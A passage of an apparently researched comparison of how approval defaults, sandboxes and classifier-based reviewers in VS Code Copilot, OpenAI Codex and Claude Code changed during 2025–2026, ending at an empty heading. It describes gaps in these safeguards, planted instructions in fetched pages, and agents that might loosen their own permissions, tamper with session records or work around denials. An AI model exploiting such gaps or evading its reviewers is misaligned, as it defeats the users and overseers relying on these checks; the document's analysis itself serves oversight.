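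GitHub's (2026) summary of the month's releases, versions 1.123 to 1.127, supports this reading. It describes Autopilot as a permission level that had become better at finishing tasks, but doesn't mention a new starting mode. GitHub would probably have mentioned one if every new chat had begun to run commands without asking. Microsoft could have switched the starting mode after its May documentation and switched it back before November's, but GitHub's summary and the release notes from August to early November show no sign of either change.

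Version 1.124 therefore made full bypass easier to find but did not change the default approval setting. Press reports closely followed Microsoft's wording, which was ambiguous. The relevant setting is the default for new chats, which a user can check by opening a new chat with unchanged settings and looking at the permission level below the chat box.

### Assisted permissions

VS Code now has assisted permissions, an option between manual approval and full bypass in which a language model assesses the risk of the agent's tool calls. GitHub (2026) explained in its October 26 announcement that the model checks requests to run a command, access a file path or open a web address, and that only those it classifies as "clearly safe" proceed without a prompt. The user has to decide on calls that the model rates as riskier or can't assess.

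A doubtful call therefore goes to the user, whereas in Cursor's Auto-review a blocked call first goes back to the agent. VS Code users should see more prompts, but they judge the borderline cases themselves. It is unclear how many more prompts they see, because neither company's announcement of the general release gives a rate of prompts or errors. Microsoft warns that the model can make mistakes, and users must confirm a warning the first time they select the mode.

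The preview must have begun between early April 2026, when GitHub's list of permission levels didn't include the mode, and the release of version 1.142, in which administrators could already allow or block it. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.142* dates that version to October 14. The general release in VS Code came with version 1.144 on October 28, two days after GitHub's announcement, which also covered the Copilot app and command-line agent.

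Individual users have to select the mode in the permissions picker, and it isn't available in sessions that use VS Code's older agent software. But an organisation can make it the starting mode for its members. From version 1.144, new chats follow the organisation's default even if the user previously picked another level, according to Releasebot's copy of the notes. Members can still switch to any level the organisation allows. If the organisation's default is unavailable, the chat opens in manual mode.

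Since version 1.142, administrators have also been able to block Allow all (the new name for Bypass Approvals), either alone or together with assisted permissions. In version 1.144, blocked levels stayed visible in the picker, greyed out with an explanation. Version 1.143 loosened approvals slightly by removing a second prompt for certain organisation-managed tool requests that the model had already approved.

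### The new harness and the return of Keep and Undo

While assisted permissions were reaching general release, Microsoft also gradually replaced Local, VS Code's original harness (the software that runs the agent), with the Copilot harness. GitHub also uses the Copilot harness in its Copilot app and command-line agent. By September 30, with version 1.140, some users may already have had the new harness as their default. Version 1.143 made it the general default for new sessions. It came out between October 19, the date on Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.143*, and October 22, when Releasebot first recorded it.

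The new harness initially lacked the Keep and Undo buttons that VS Code users had relied on since the preview. Microsoft acknowledged complaints that accepting or rejecting edits in the editor had become "challenging". Version 1.143 restored Keep for whole files, but only for users who turned on an experimental setting. Clicking it only removed the file from the list of changes to review. Undo was still missing, but users could discard changes with git or in the Agents window, a separate window for managing sessions.

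Version 1.144 brought Keep and Undo back to the editor on October 28, for individual changes as well as whole files. Both were on by default, though Microsoft still labelled them experimental. Anyone who got the new harness with version 1.143 went without them for about a week, and people in the earlier rollout may have waited a month. Version 1.145, released a week after 1.144, improved the buttons for cases where the agent edits the same file several times in parallel.

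The number of prompts didn't change during the gap, because Copilot had always saved workspace edits without asking. But the case for saving without asking depends on users being able to see and reverse a bad edit easily, which was harder for a few weeks. Even now, the list of changes doesn't include anything the agent changed through a terminal command, so a user who reviews only that list can miss a file that a script rewrote.

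The new harness also loosened approvals in ways not mentioned in the release notes for version 1.143. When the agent fetches a web page in the Local harness, the user decides whether it may contact the address and whether the returned text may enter the conversation. The second decision gives the user a chance to spot planted instructions. Microsoft says the Copilot harness has no separate prompt for that decision. Users on the default settings were also moved to the new harness, so they are now asked about one fewer kind of action.

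The Copilot harness can also approve a read-only or sandboxed command before checking the user's terminal rules. A rule that requires approval for a command may therefore have no effect, much as Cursor's allowlist stopped controlling which commands ran once Cursor added its sandbox. Similarly, an organisation's policy that rules out automatic approval for a tool doesn't always produce a prompt in a Copilot session.

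The change of harness also brought stricter enforcement for organisations that centrally manage permissions or require sandboxing. The Local harness couldn't enforce some of those rules, so version 1.142 moved these organisations' full chat sessions to the Copilot harness. Administrators who needed more time could keep Local temporarily, but without that enforcement in Local sessions.

### Sandboxes and worktrees

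Microsoft also tested making a sandbox part of the default, as Cursor had done in 2025. Before late August 2026, it turned on sandboxing in the Local harness for half of VS Code users. It returned the rollout to zero in version 1.135, on August 26. According to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, Microsoft had found no specific problem that blocked the rollout, but wanted to concentrate on the new harness rather than support the sandbox in the old one.

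Sandboxing remains optional in the Copilot harness. A user who turns it on while staying in manual mode, even for extra safety, should see fewer prompts, because the software can approve sandboxed commands automatically. In the example task, the tests and the download could run without a prompt, because the sandbox allows outbound network access by default. Discarding uncommitted changes might also need no approval, depending on whether the sandbox permits writes to the git folder.

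The biggest exception to the manual starting point is in the Agents window, where a user can run a session in a git *worktree*, a second working folder attached to the same repository, so that two tasks don't interfere with each other. According to Microsoft's documentation, these sessions "always use Allow all". They therefore bypass all approvals, whatever permission level the user has chosen elsewhere.

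A worktree protects the user's unfinished work in the main folder if the agent discards uncommitted changes in the worktree. But according to Microsoft's security guide, a worktree separates files and doesn't limit access to the machine or to outside services. The agent could still push commits or edit a file elsewhere on the disk without asking, unless the user has turned on a sandbox that stops it. In this one kind of session, VS Code's default is looser than Cursor's Auto-review, which sends commands that can't run in the sandbox to a classifier.

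VS Code users can select another company's agent, Claude or Codex, in place of Copilot, and each has its own permission modes.

### The seven actions under each mode

The table applies when the agent uses its editing tool for the file outside the workspace and the user has no saved approvals. The first three rows show what happens by default, and the others show modes or settings that a user has to choose. The range for assisted permissions is wide because the result depends on how the model judges each action.

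| Mode or setting | Applies to | Actions that cause a prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent mode as first released, February 2025 | Everyone in the preview | Tests, download, discard, push | 4 |
| Manual mode since September 2025 (1.104), still the default in late 2026 | Ordinary sessions, unless an organisation sets another default | Tests, download, discard, push, outside edit | 5 |
| Worktree session in the Agents window, 2026 | Users who run a session in a worktree | None | 0 |
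| Manual mode with the sandbox on | Users who turn it on, or whose organisation requires it | Outside edit; possibly the discard and the push | 1–3 |
| Assisted permissions, generally available since October 2026 (1.144) | Users who select it, or whose organisation makes it the default | Any of the five that the model doesn't consider low-risk | 0–5 |
| Allow all or Autopilot | Users who select it | None | 0 |

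## OpenAI Codex: from Suggest mode to free action inside a sandbox

OpenAI loosened the default in Codex almost three months before Cursor put its own agent in a sandbox by default. In April 2025, users had to approve every edit and nearly every command unless they chose another mode. From August 2025, OpenAI recommended letting Codex edit files and run commands without asking in any version-controlled folder, as long as it stayed inside a sandbox. This reduced the number of prompts in the example task from six to four. OpenAI has kept that default since, and most of its later changes concern who answers the remaining prompts and what the agent may do in folders the user doesn't trust.

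### Three modes at launch

According to OpenAI's April 2025 README, the first release of Codex's command-line program had three modes. Suggest, the default, let the agent read files in the repository but required approval for every file write and for any shell command that did more than read. Auto Edit removed the approval requirement for file changes. Full Auto also removed it for commands, but those commands had no network access and could write only to the working folder and temporary files. In a help article, OpenAI recommended Suggest for "safe exploration, code reviews, learning a codebase".

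Codex warned users who started Auto Edit or Full Auto in a folder that git wasn't tracking. OpenAI reasoned that version control gives the user a safety net, and the later default is based on the same idea.

Enforcement of Full Auto's limits depended on the operating system. On macOS, Codex ran commands under Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. On Linux, Codex had no sandbox by default, so nothing enforced the limits unless the user ran it in a Docker container with a firewall, as OpenAI recommended.

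By mid-2025, OpenAI had rewritten the program and replaced the three modes with two separate settings, one for the sandbox and one for approvals. The default combined a read-only sandbox with an approval policy named `untrusted`. Under this policy, Codex ran a built-in set of harmless commands such as `cat` and `ls` without asking and asked before running anything else, so the example task still produced six prompts. According to OpenAI's README at the time, commands the user approved ran outside the sandbox because approval implied trust.

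The `--full-auto` option now combined a sandbox that allowed writing in the workspace with a policy named `on-failure`. Under this policy, Codex ran each command in the sandbox first and, if it ended with an error code, asked whether to run it again outside. This helped when a package download failed because the network was off. But test programs also end with an error code when a test fails, so an ordinary bug could lead to a request to leave the sandbox.

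### August 2025: the Auto preset becomes the recommendation

Version 0.15.0, released around August 7, 2025, changed the recommended starting mode. Its release notes, preserved in NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.15.0*, announced a new first-run flow. When a user marked a folder as trusted, Codex applied the `workspace-write` sandbox and a new approval policy, `on-request`. Codex recommended this setup for git repositories. OpenAI's later documentation calls the combination the Auto preset.

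Under `on-request`, the model decides when to ask for approval. The release notes describe the policy as "somewhat of a balance between the existing on-failure and never" options. In the message attached to the August 5 code change, OpenAI (2025) argued that a model that knew the limits of its sandbox could judge when a command had to run outside it. OpenAI cited some local testing, which suggested that this "works pretty well". Within days, the policy was part of the recommended default.

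That is little evidence for a new default, but the design doesn't rely on the model's judgement to keep it inside the sandbox. If the model misjudges a command and runs it without requesting approval, the operating system blocks whatever the sandbox forbids. The command fails, and the model can then request approval.

In the August 2025 README, OpenAI recommended that Codex be allowed to run commands and write files in the workspace without approval if the folder was under version control. Codex still needed permission to write elsewhere, use the network or update git. For other folders, OpenAI recommended a read-only sandbox, in which Codex needed permission for edits as well. In a sample settings file in the same README, OpenAI still labelled the settings it recommended for version-controlled folders, `workspace-write` and `on-request`, "full-auto mode".

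The change removed the prompts for workspace edits and test runs, but it also restricted what test runs could access. Under the mid-2025 default, a test command ran outside the sandbox once the user approved it, with the developer's full access to the disk and the network. The Auto preset runs the same command inside the sandbox without an approval prompt. The new default was probably safer for users who had approved every test run without reading the command.

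### The trust question

The looser default depended on whether the user said they trusted the folder. OpenAI's *[config] Onboarding flow with persistence*, the code change behind the new flow, shows when Codex asked. Codex first checked whether the user had already set an approval policy or a sandbox mode, for example in the settings file or as a command-line option. If so, it kept those settings and skipped the question. If not, and the user had already trusted the folder, Codex applied the Auto preset. Otherwise it showed the trust screen, and it saved a yes so that it wouldn't ask about that folder again.

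Existing users who hadn't configured anything therefore encountered the new default the next time they opened a folder, while those who had chosen their own settings kept them. The screen replaced an older one that only warned users when a folder wasn't under version control and let them continue or quit.

A single answer settled both whether the developer trusted the folder and whether the agent should run commands unprompted. Trust in a folder depends mainly on its contents, such as instructions that a stranger may have planted in it, while letting the agent run commands unprompted also depends on how far the developer trusts the agent. Someone who wrote every file in a project can easily say they trust the folder without having thought about whether the agent should run commands unprompted.

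By 2026, the answer also determined whether Codex loaded the project's own configuration, including its rules and hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points). A malicious repository could use these to change how the agent behaved.

### What the sandbox allows and when Codex asks

The user can set the two separately, but the effect of one depends on the other. With `workspace-write` and `on-request`, the agent runs the tests without asking but requests approval for the download, because the sandbox blocks the network. If the user changes only the approval policy, to `never`, the tests still run but the download fails because the agent can't request approval. If the user changes only the sandbox, to read-only, the agent has to ask before it edits a source file.

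The `danger-full-access` setting removes the sandbox, which leaves Codex few reasons to prompt the user under the `on-request` approval policy. Crosley (2026) points out in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* that OpenAI gives two examples of what triggers a prompt, leaving the sandbox and using the network, and that full access removes both triggers. Prompts can still come from other sources, such as the user's own command rules, but a user who combines full access with a cautious-sounding approval policy may see almost none. Since version 0.47.0 (October 2025), Codex has shown a warning when a user turns on full access, according to the release notes in GitClear's *Codex*.

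Because the two settings are independent, a simple preference can also be harder to configure. In spring 2026, a user on OpenAI's forum asked how to make Codex request approval before changing code (*How to get Codex to ask for approval before making any changes*). Another participant suggested plan mode, which wasn't what the user wanted. The closest option is the read-only sandbox with `on-request`, but "read-only" suggests that the agent can't edit at all.

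OpenAI says the Auto preset keeps `.git` read-only inside the workspace, as well as `.agents` and `.codex`, if they exist, and everything in them. In a git worktree, `.git` is a small file that points to the real git folder, and Codex protects that folder too. OpenAI doesn't explain why it protects `.codex`, but the folder holds project settings and rules, so the aim is presumably to stop an agent from loosening its own limits. Cursor, by contrast, stopped requiring approval for sandboxed edits to its agent's rules and skills.

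The sandbox is less strict about reading. When OpenAI introduced `workspace-write`, a sandboxed command could read any file on the system, as in Cursor. With the network off, however, it is much harder for a hijacked agent to send out what it reads. Users can turn the network on for sandboxed commands and restrict it to chosen addresses. Cursor has allowed access to a list of common sites by default since February 2026, but Codex doesn't.

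Codex can ask for approval before using a tool from an outside program if the tool is labelled as having side effects, and it always asks if the tool is labelled as destructive. Both checks depend on the tool's maker having labelled it correctly.

In January 2026, OpenAI turned on web search by default, letting the agent get information from the web without an approval prompt. By default, the search uses a cache of web results that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. The agent's commands still have no network access. OpenAI says the cache reduces exposure to prompt injection, but users should still treat the results as untrusted because a page may have contained planted instructions when OpenAI indexed it. In full bypass, search uses live results by default.

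### A temporary fallback on Windows

For a few weeks in autumn 2025, Codex was stricter on Windows. An October 28 code change made Codex switch `workspace-write` to read-only when it ran directly on Windows, even if the user had configured `workspace-write`. Codex also skipped the trust question there, so new folders stayed read-only. OpenAI probably did this because Codex had no sandbox it could rely on by default on Windows, so the Auto preset would have let commands run without approval and outside a sandbox.

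The change steered users who wanted fewer prompts towards either WSL (Linux inside Windows) or full access. Full access undid the precaution, since it removed both the sandbox and most of the prompts. On November 18, OpenAI changed Codex so that when a Windows user chose the Auto preset, it offered to turn on its own Windows sandbox instead of suggesting installing WSL. These dates are for the code changes, and the releases may have followed some days later.

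### Auto-review, step by step

In October 2025, an experimental setting added a model's assessment of a command's risk to the approval prompt, but the user still made the decision (OpenAI, 2025). Auto-review, released in late April 2026, has a reviewer model decide instead.

The process starts when the agent tries to do something the sandbox or approval rules don't allow. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the triggers as commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the writable folders, certain tool calls, and visits to a new website in the agent's browser. Requests to control other applications on the computer still go to the user.

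Codex sends the request to a separate agent whose only task is to decide whether the action should run. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the separation matters because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their output. It doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does. At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low reasoning level.

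The reviewer weighs the risk against what the user has authorised. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. In the example task, the reviewer would have had a reason to approve the push if the user had asked the agent to push its commits. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

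Approved actions run immediately. After a denial, Codex gives the main agent the reviewer's reason and tells it not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent must either continue with a safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews of that turn. Claude Code instead goes back to prompting the user after repeated blocks. A Codex user who disagrees with a denial can type `/approve` and select the action, which allows one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too and receives the user's approval as input, but it can still deny the action.

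Auto-review doesn't change the sandbox, so the network stays off and the protected folders stay protected until the reviewer approves a specific request. The reviewer checks only requests to go beyond these limits, not everything the agent does. A harmful action inside the workspace, such as deleting source files that the user hasn't committed, never reaches it. Discarding changes through git does, because that requires writing to the git folder, which is read-only. OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stopped for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

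### Auto-review is an option, not the starting mode

Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, according to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026. Trębacz and colleagues introduced Auto-review as "a safer default for deploying coding agents", but in the same article they use "Default mode" to mean that users approve requests themselves.

OpenAI's September 2026 documentation is more explicit. *权限* ("Permissions"), a page in Chinese, recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks and lists the user as the reviewer in that mode. By then, OpenAI's desktop app was called ChatGPT. Users had to enable Auto-review or Full access in the app's settings before that mode appeared in the permissions menu. Enabling a mode did not select it or change existing chats.

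Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no change of default reviewer from late October to November 18, so Auto-review has almost certainly never been the general default in Codex. OpenAI still requires users to choose it, whereas Cursor made its own Auto-review the default for new users.

Sessions with models for security work may be an exception and start under different rules. The changelog for version 0.147.0, in August, lists "Add safer TUI defaults for cyber models" (the TUI is Codex's terminal interface) but gives no details.

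### Summer 2026: fewer options and stricter failures

Between June and August 2026, OpenAI removed several older ways to set approvals. Most of these changes left the Auto preset unchanged and affected people who had configured Codex.

The `on-failure` policy went first. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.143.0-alpha.11* (2026) records its removal in a test version of June 24.

Version 0.147.0, released on August 7, added the command-line option `--approve-for-me`. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI v0.147.0* that the option turns on Auto-review for one session, so the user doesn't have to align three separate settings. The release didn't change what happens when a user types only `codex`.

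The same release removed `--full-auto` from `codex exec`, the command for running Codex in scripts. OpenAI's release notes, as copied by NewReleases, list the deprecation under 0.128.0 and the removal under 0.147.0, with `--sandbox workspace-write` as the replacement. Vaughan's two articles each get one of these versions wrong. One dates the deprecation to 0.138, and the other dates the removal to a test version of 0.152.0. The name `--full-auto` had become misleading, since its meaning had changed at least once and the interactive default had come to match it.

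The release notes for 0.147.0 list a requirement for "explicit trust for unfamiliar local projects" under bug fixes. Codex had shown a trust prompt since August 2025, although Vaughan presents it as a new protection. The fix appears to reverse a change made after 0.146.0, because the detailed changelog lists one change that trusted undecided local projects automatically and a later one, also before 0.147.0, that made Codex ask first. The automatic version may therefore never have reached users of stable releases.

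On August 20, version 0.149.0 retired the `untrusted` approval policy, which had been the default in mid-2025. Crosley, who quotes OpenAI's description of the change, tested the next version and found that Codex refused to start a session if the setting was still present. This was safer than silently switching users to `on-request`, which prompts for approval less often. But users who had combined `untrusted` with a writable workspace, so that the agent edited files freely but asked before running most commands, had no direct replacement. They could write rules for particular commands, but Crosley notes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, such rules apply only to commands that run outside the sandbox.

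Codex still uses "untrusted" as a label for folders. Version 0.149.0 also removed the built-in set of harmless commands, so in a folder the user has marked untrusted, Codex now asks before running any command, even `ls`, unless a rule allows it.

OpenAI also changed what happens when a safeguard fails. In 0.147.0, Codex started denying network access if an update to the network policy failed. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports a broader change in 0.150.0, dated August 26 in Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.150.0* (2026). Before that version, the Linux and Windows sandboxes let a command access a file path if Codex couldn't determine whether the policy allowed it. From 0.150.0, they blocked such access, as the macOS sandbox already did.

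That report is less certain than the others. Vaughan relies on another guide rather than on OpenAI's notes, and attributes the old behaviour to the limits of Landlock, a Linux security feature. By June, OpenAI's documentation already listed a different program, bubblewrap, as the basis of the default Linux sandbox. If the report is right, the number of prompts hardly changed, but the sandbox that Codex relies on when it skips prompts became more dependable.

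Since version 0.169.0, released on November 13, `codex exec`, which runs Codex in scripts, has ignored a project's own configuration in an untrusted folder, even if the user explicitly allows writing there. Users can add `--trust` to save the folder as trusted. Version 0.167.0, released a week earlier, documented command rules that require fresh approval from a person, which users can apply to commands they don't want the reviewer to decide on.

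### The seven actions in Codex

The table assumes that the agent asks for approval whenever the sandbox would block an action. Inventive HQ's *How to configure sandbox modes* confirms that package installations and pushes lead to prompts under the Auto preset. The macOS sandbox protected the git folder before the Linux sandbox did, so the agent may at first have discarded some Linux users' changes without asking. In a read-only sandbox, the tests need approval only if they write files.

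| Default or mode | Applies to | Actions that cause a prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest, April 2025 | Users who chose no other mode | Workspace edit, tests, download, discard, push, outside edit | 6 |
| Read-only sandbox with `untrusted`, mid-2025 | Users who had changed no settings | Workspace edit, tests, download, discard, push, outside edit | 6 |
| Auto preset, since August 2025 (0.15.0) | Trusted folders; recommended for those under version control | Download, discard, push, outside edit | 4 |
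| Read-only sandbox with `on-request`, since August 2025 | Recommended for folders without version control; also the fallback on Windows in autumn 2025 | Workspace edit, download, discard, push, outside edit; possibly the tests | 5–6 |
| Folder marked untrusted, since August 2026 (0.149.0) | Users who have marked the folder untrusted and written no rules | Tests, download, discard, push, outside edit; possibly the workspace edit, and the read if the agent uses a command for it | 5–7 |
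| Auto preset with Auto-review, since April 2026 | Users who select it | Usually none; the agent may ask after a denial | Usually 0 |
| Full bypass (`--yolo`) | Users who select it | None | 0 |

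## Claude Code: from asking before each change to auto mode by default

From February 2025, Claude Code started in manual mode by default, and a user who had changed no settings had to approve six of the seven actions in the example task. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, and the same task usually produces no prompts. By the end of September, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

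### Manual approval and the first ways around it

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, with manual mode as its default. Manual mode was still the default when *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) described it in August 2026, a few days before Anthropic replaced it.

By summer 2025, users could choose two looser modes. Accept-edits mode let the agent change workspace files without asking, which reduced the example task from six prompts to five. The option `--dangerously-skip-permissions` turned on full bypass. According to Anthropic, the first interactive session in full bypass shows a warning that asks the user to accept responsibility, and on Linux and macOS Claude Code will not start in this mode with administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox.

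In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox where shell commands could run without the user's approval. Users had to turn it on, so the approval default stayed the same. Edits made with the agent's editing tool still needed approval in manual mode, even if a sandboxed command could have made the same change.

Anthropic also made small changes to manual mode. Manual mode lets a built-in set of read-only commands run without a prompt, and in April 2026 version 2.1.111 extended this to commands with wildcards, such as `ls *.ts`, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). A day later, version 2.1.113 tightened the rules that users write, so that an allow rule for `find` no longer covered the options that delete files or run other programs. The release also fixed a bug that let commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

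### Auto mode as an option, March to July 2026

Auto mode began as a research preview for the Team plan on March 24, 2026, according to AI News Hub's *Claude Code Gets Auto Mode With AI-Based Permission Controls* (2026). Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) also dates the preview to that week, which covered versions 2.1.83 to 2.1.85.

Over the next three and a half months, Anthropic made the mode available to more people and easier to select. On April 16, version 2.1.111 dropped the requirement to start Claude Code with `--enable-auto-mode` and opened auto mode to Max subscribers using the Opus 4.7 model. The same release added a tool that reads past sessions and proposes an allowlist, so Anthropic was still working to reduce prompts in manual mode too. In the week of May 18, Anthropic extended auto mode to the Pro plan and added support for Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model.

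Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider waited longest for auto mode. In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) offered it to them on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, but only if they set an environment variable. Version 2.1.207 removed that step (release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207*). *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (Ishikawa, 2026) dates the release to July 10. The release in effect made auto mode generally available, since users on cloud providers and subscription plans could now select it without first unlocking it.

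None of these releases changed the starting mode, so a user who installed every update but left the settings alone still had to approve edits and commands in July.

### What the classifier reviews

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's own rules first. A deny rule blocks the action, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets it run without review. An ask rule still produces a prompt, so a user who wants to approve every `git push` can write an ask rule for that command and otherwise stay in auto mode.

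If no rule decides whether an action can run, reads and ordinary workspace edits skip the classifier, and nearly everything else goes to it. Edits to protected files and folders also go to the classifier, even if they are inside the workspace and an allow rule covers them. The protected list includes the git folder, shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings, so the classifier checks any attempt by an agent to loosen its own permissions by editing a settings file.

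The user's rules come first in auto mode, with broad allow rules as the main exception. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as `Bash(*)`, which allows any shell command, and `Bash(python*)`, which allows any Python program. It also suspends rules that allow package managers' `run` commands, which execute scripts the project defines. Claude Code doesn't change the settings file, and the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

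Anthropic found that in June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule of this kind, either for all shell commands or for an interpreter. These users may find auto mode stricter than their previous setup, because commands that used to run unchecked now go to the classifier. Cursor's Auto-review, by contrast, doesn't set broad entries aside.

The classifier is usually Claude Sonnet 5, whatever model the agent runs on. When Claude Code sends the classifier a request directly, the request includes the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple lookups, and the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, but not the results of those actions. Text an attacker plants in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, although it can still mislead the agent. A separate check scans incoming results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

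Leaving out results also means the classifier may lack facts that the agent has learned. Claude Code makes up for this in one important case: before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether there is any.

Agents can also delegate work to other agents, called subagents. The classifier checks the task description before a subagent starts, reviews its actions under the same rules, and reviews its work again before the main agent reads the report. If the final check flags a problem, the main agent still gets the report, with a warning attached.

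### What the user says counts

The default rules let the agent push to the project's own repository, including the main branch. They block production deployments, commands that download code and immediately run it, and force pushes, which can overwrite other people's commits.

A user can change what the classifier blocks by writing to the agent. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the reason for it has passed. The classifier rereads the conversation each time rather than storing the restriction as a rule, so the restriction may be lost if Claude Code summarises older messages in a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

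Users have to be more specific when they permit an action than when they prohibit one. For example, telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because the user also has to name the branch. An approval that is specific enough normally covers one action. Some blocks, including those on sending code or secrets to an outside destination, can't be lifted by any message. In those cases, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

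### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, it usually gives the agent only the name of the rule as the reason. The user sees a notification and can open a list of recently blocked actions to approve one for a retry.

Claude Code resumes prompting after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and users can't change these limits. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on, so the pause may be brief. The fallback therefore works more like a request for someone to check what is going wrong than like a return to manual mode.

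If Claude Code reaches either limit in a run that can't show a prompt, such as one started by a script, it skips the action and continues with the rest of the task.

Since September, Anthropic's servers have been able to review Claude Code's actions as part of the agent's ordinary model requests, which avoids a separate call to the classifier. If the server doesn't return an expected verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

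### Tighter rules before the switch

Anthropic added several blocks to auto mode while it was still optional. The one most relevant to the example task came in mid-June 2026, when version 2.1.183 began to block `git reset --hard`, `git clean -fd` and similar commands in auto mode unless the user had asked to discard local work (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*; Anthropic, 2026, digest for the week of June 15).

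The release also blocked `terraform destroy` and its equivalents in Pulumi and CDK. Developers use these three tools to create cloud servers and databases from configuration files, and `destroy` deletes what the files describe. The agent could run these commands only if the user had asked to delete that particular set of resources.

Two releases with smaller changes followed within about three weeks. Version 2.1.193 added an optional setting that sends all shell commands to the classifier, and began showing why an action was denied (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.193*). Version 2.1.205 blocked the agent from tampering with the files that record its sessions (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205*). Claude Code stores information for its own checks in those files, so an agent that rewrote them might have interfered with later reviews.

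Anthropic tightened accept-edits mode as well. Since version 2.1.160, released in the first week of June, Claude Code has required approval in that mode before writing to files that can run code, such as shell startup files and build tool configuration. Microsoft had introduced a similar requirement for dotfiles in VS Code nine months earlier, but it applied to everyone using the default setting.

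### "Default" becomes "Manual"

Claude Code's manual mode was named "default" until summer 2026. Version 2.1.200 renamed it "Manual" in the terminal, the help text and the VS Code and JetBrains extensions (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*). Anthropic (2026) lists the change in its digest for the week of June 29.

The renaming changed no permissions, and "Manual" was still the default that day. Six weeks later, it was no longer the default on most subscription plans, so the old name would have been wrong. Anthropic may have chosen the new name with this in mind, but it gave no reason in the release notes.

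### August 14: the starting mode changes

Anthropic announced the new default on August 7 and began applying it a week later, about eleven weeks after Cursor made Auto-review the default for new users. It justified the change with several tests, including one in which 1,053 paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught.

Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.228* (2026) dates the minimum version for macOS and Linux to August 11, three days before the default changed. Anthropic released the minimum version for Windows the same week. People who hadn't updated by August 14 would have stayed in manual mode until they did.

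Unlike Cursor, Anthropic changed the default for existing users as well as new ones. Anyone on the three plans who had never set a starting mode got a notice in Claude Code, and their next sessions opened in auto mode. In the example task, they went from six prompts to none without choosing to. The change was larger than any single default change in Cursor, Codex or VS Code, and it affected people who had used manual approval for more than a year.

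People who had set a different starting mode kept it. They might see a single question about switching, which was a gentler nudge than Cursor's pre-ticked checkbox. If a Team administrator had set the mode for the organisation, nothing changed for its members.

Administrators can set the starting mode for everyone in the organisation with `defaultMode` in the managed settings. They can also remove auto mode with `disableAutoMode`. Since version 2.1.251, a session already running in auto mode leaves it on receiving that setting, whereas earlier versions let the session finish in auto mode. Enterprise administrators could also use the managed settings to adopt the new default before Anthropic applied it to them.

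Individual users set the starting mode in their personal settings file. A project's settings file can't start a session in auto mode, so a downloaded repository can't turn off a user's approval prompts this way.

Users who start in another mode may still enter auto mode through plan mode, in which the agent studies the project and proposes changes before making any. When it presents the plan, the first option is normally "Yes, and use auto mode". Choosing it approves the plan and leaves the remaining decisions to the classifier. Another option keeps manual approval for edits.

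### Late September: every plan and provider

In August, Anthropic said it planned to extend the default to Enterprise, the Claude API and the cloud providers within about a month, but this took seven weeks from the announcement. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), auto mode became the starting mode on September 25 for interactive sessions on other companies' cloud platforms and for users who had turned off telemetry (the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic). On September 28, it became the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions "on every plan and provider".

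Anthropic's documentation instead attributes the whole change to version 2.1.283, which most likely came out on September 25. The changelog entries for these weeks have dates but no version numbers. However, Anthropic says Sonnet 5.5 needs version 2.1.284 or later, and the changelog adds that model on September 28, so 2.1.283 was probably the release before. If so, some Enterprise and API customers got the new default one release, or three days, later than the documentation implies.

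On Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry, auto mode works only with newer models, so sessions with older models still start in manual mode. Customers on those platforms may also pay for the classifier. Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for it on August 7 and planned to do the same elsewhere, but according to its documentation, separate classifier calls still count towards usage on Enterprise plans, the API and the cloud platforms.

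Anthropic tried auto mode as the default for scripts, then withdrew it. On September 29, it made auto mode the default on cloud platforms or with telemetry off for `claude -p`, the command that runs Claude Code without an interactive session. It did the same for programs built with the Python version of its Agent SDK. On October 16, it returned these sessions to manual mode, along with those on fresh installations. The changelog doesn't explain the reversal, but the default matters more in a script because nobody is there to answer a prompt. An action that needs approval normally can't go ahead in manual mode, while in auto mode it runs if the classifier allows it.

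### The October announcement

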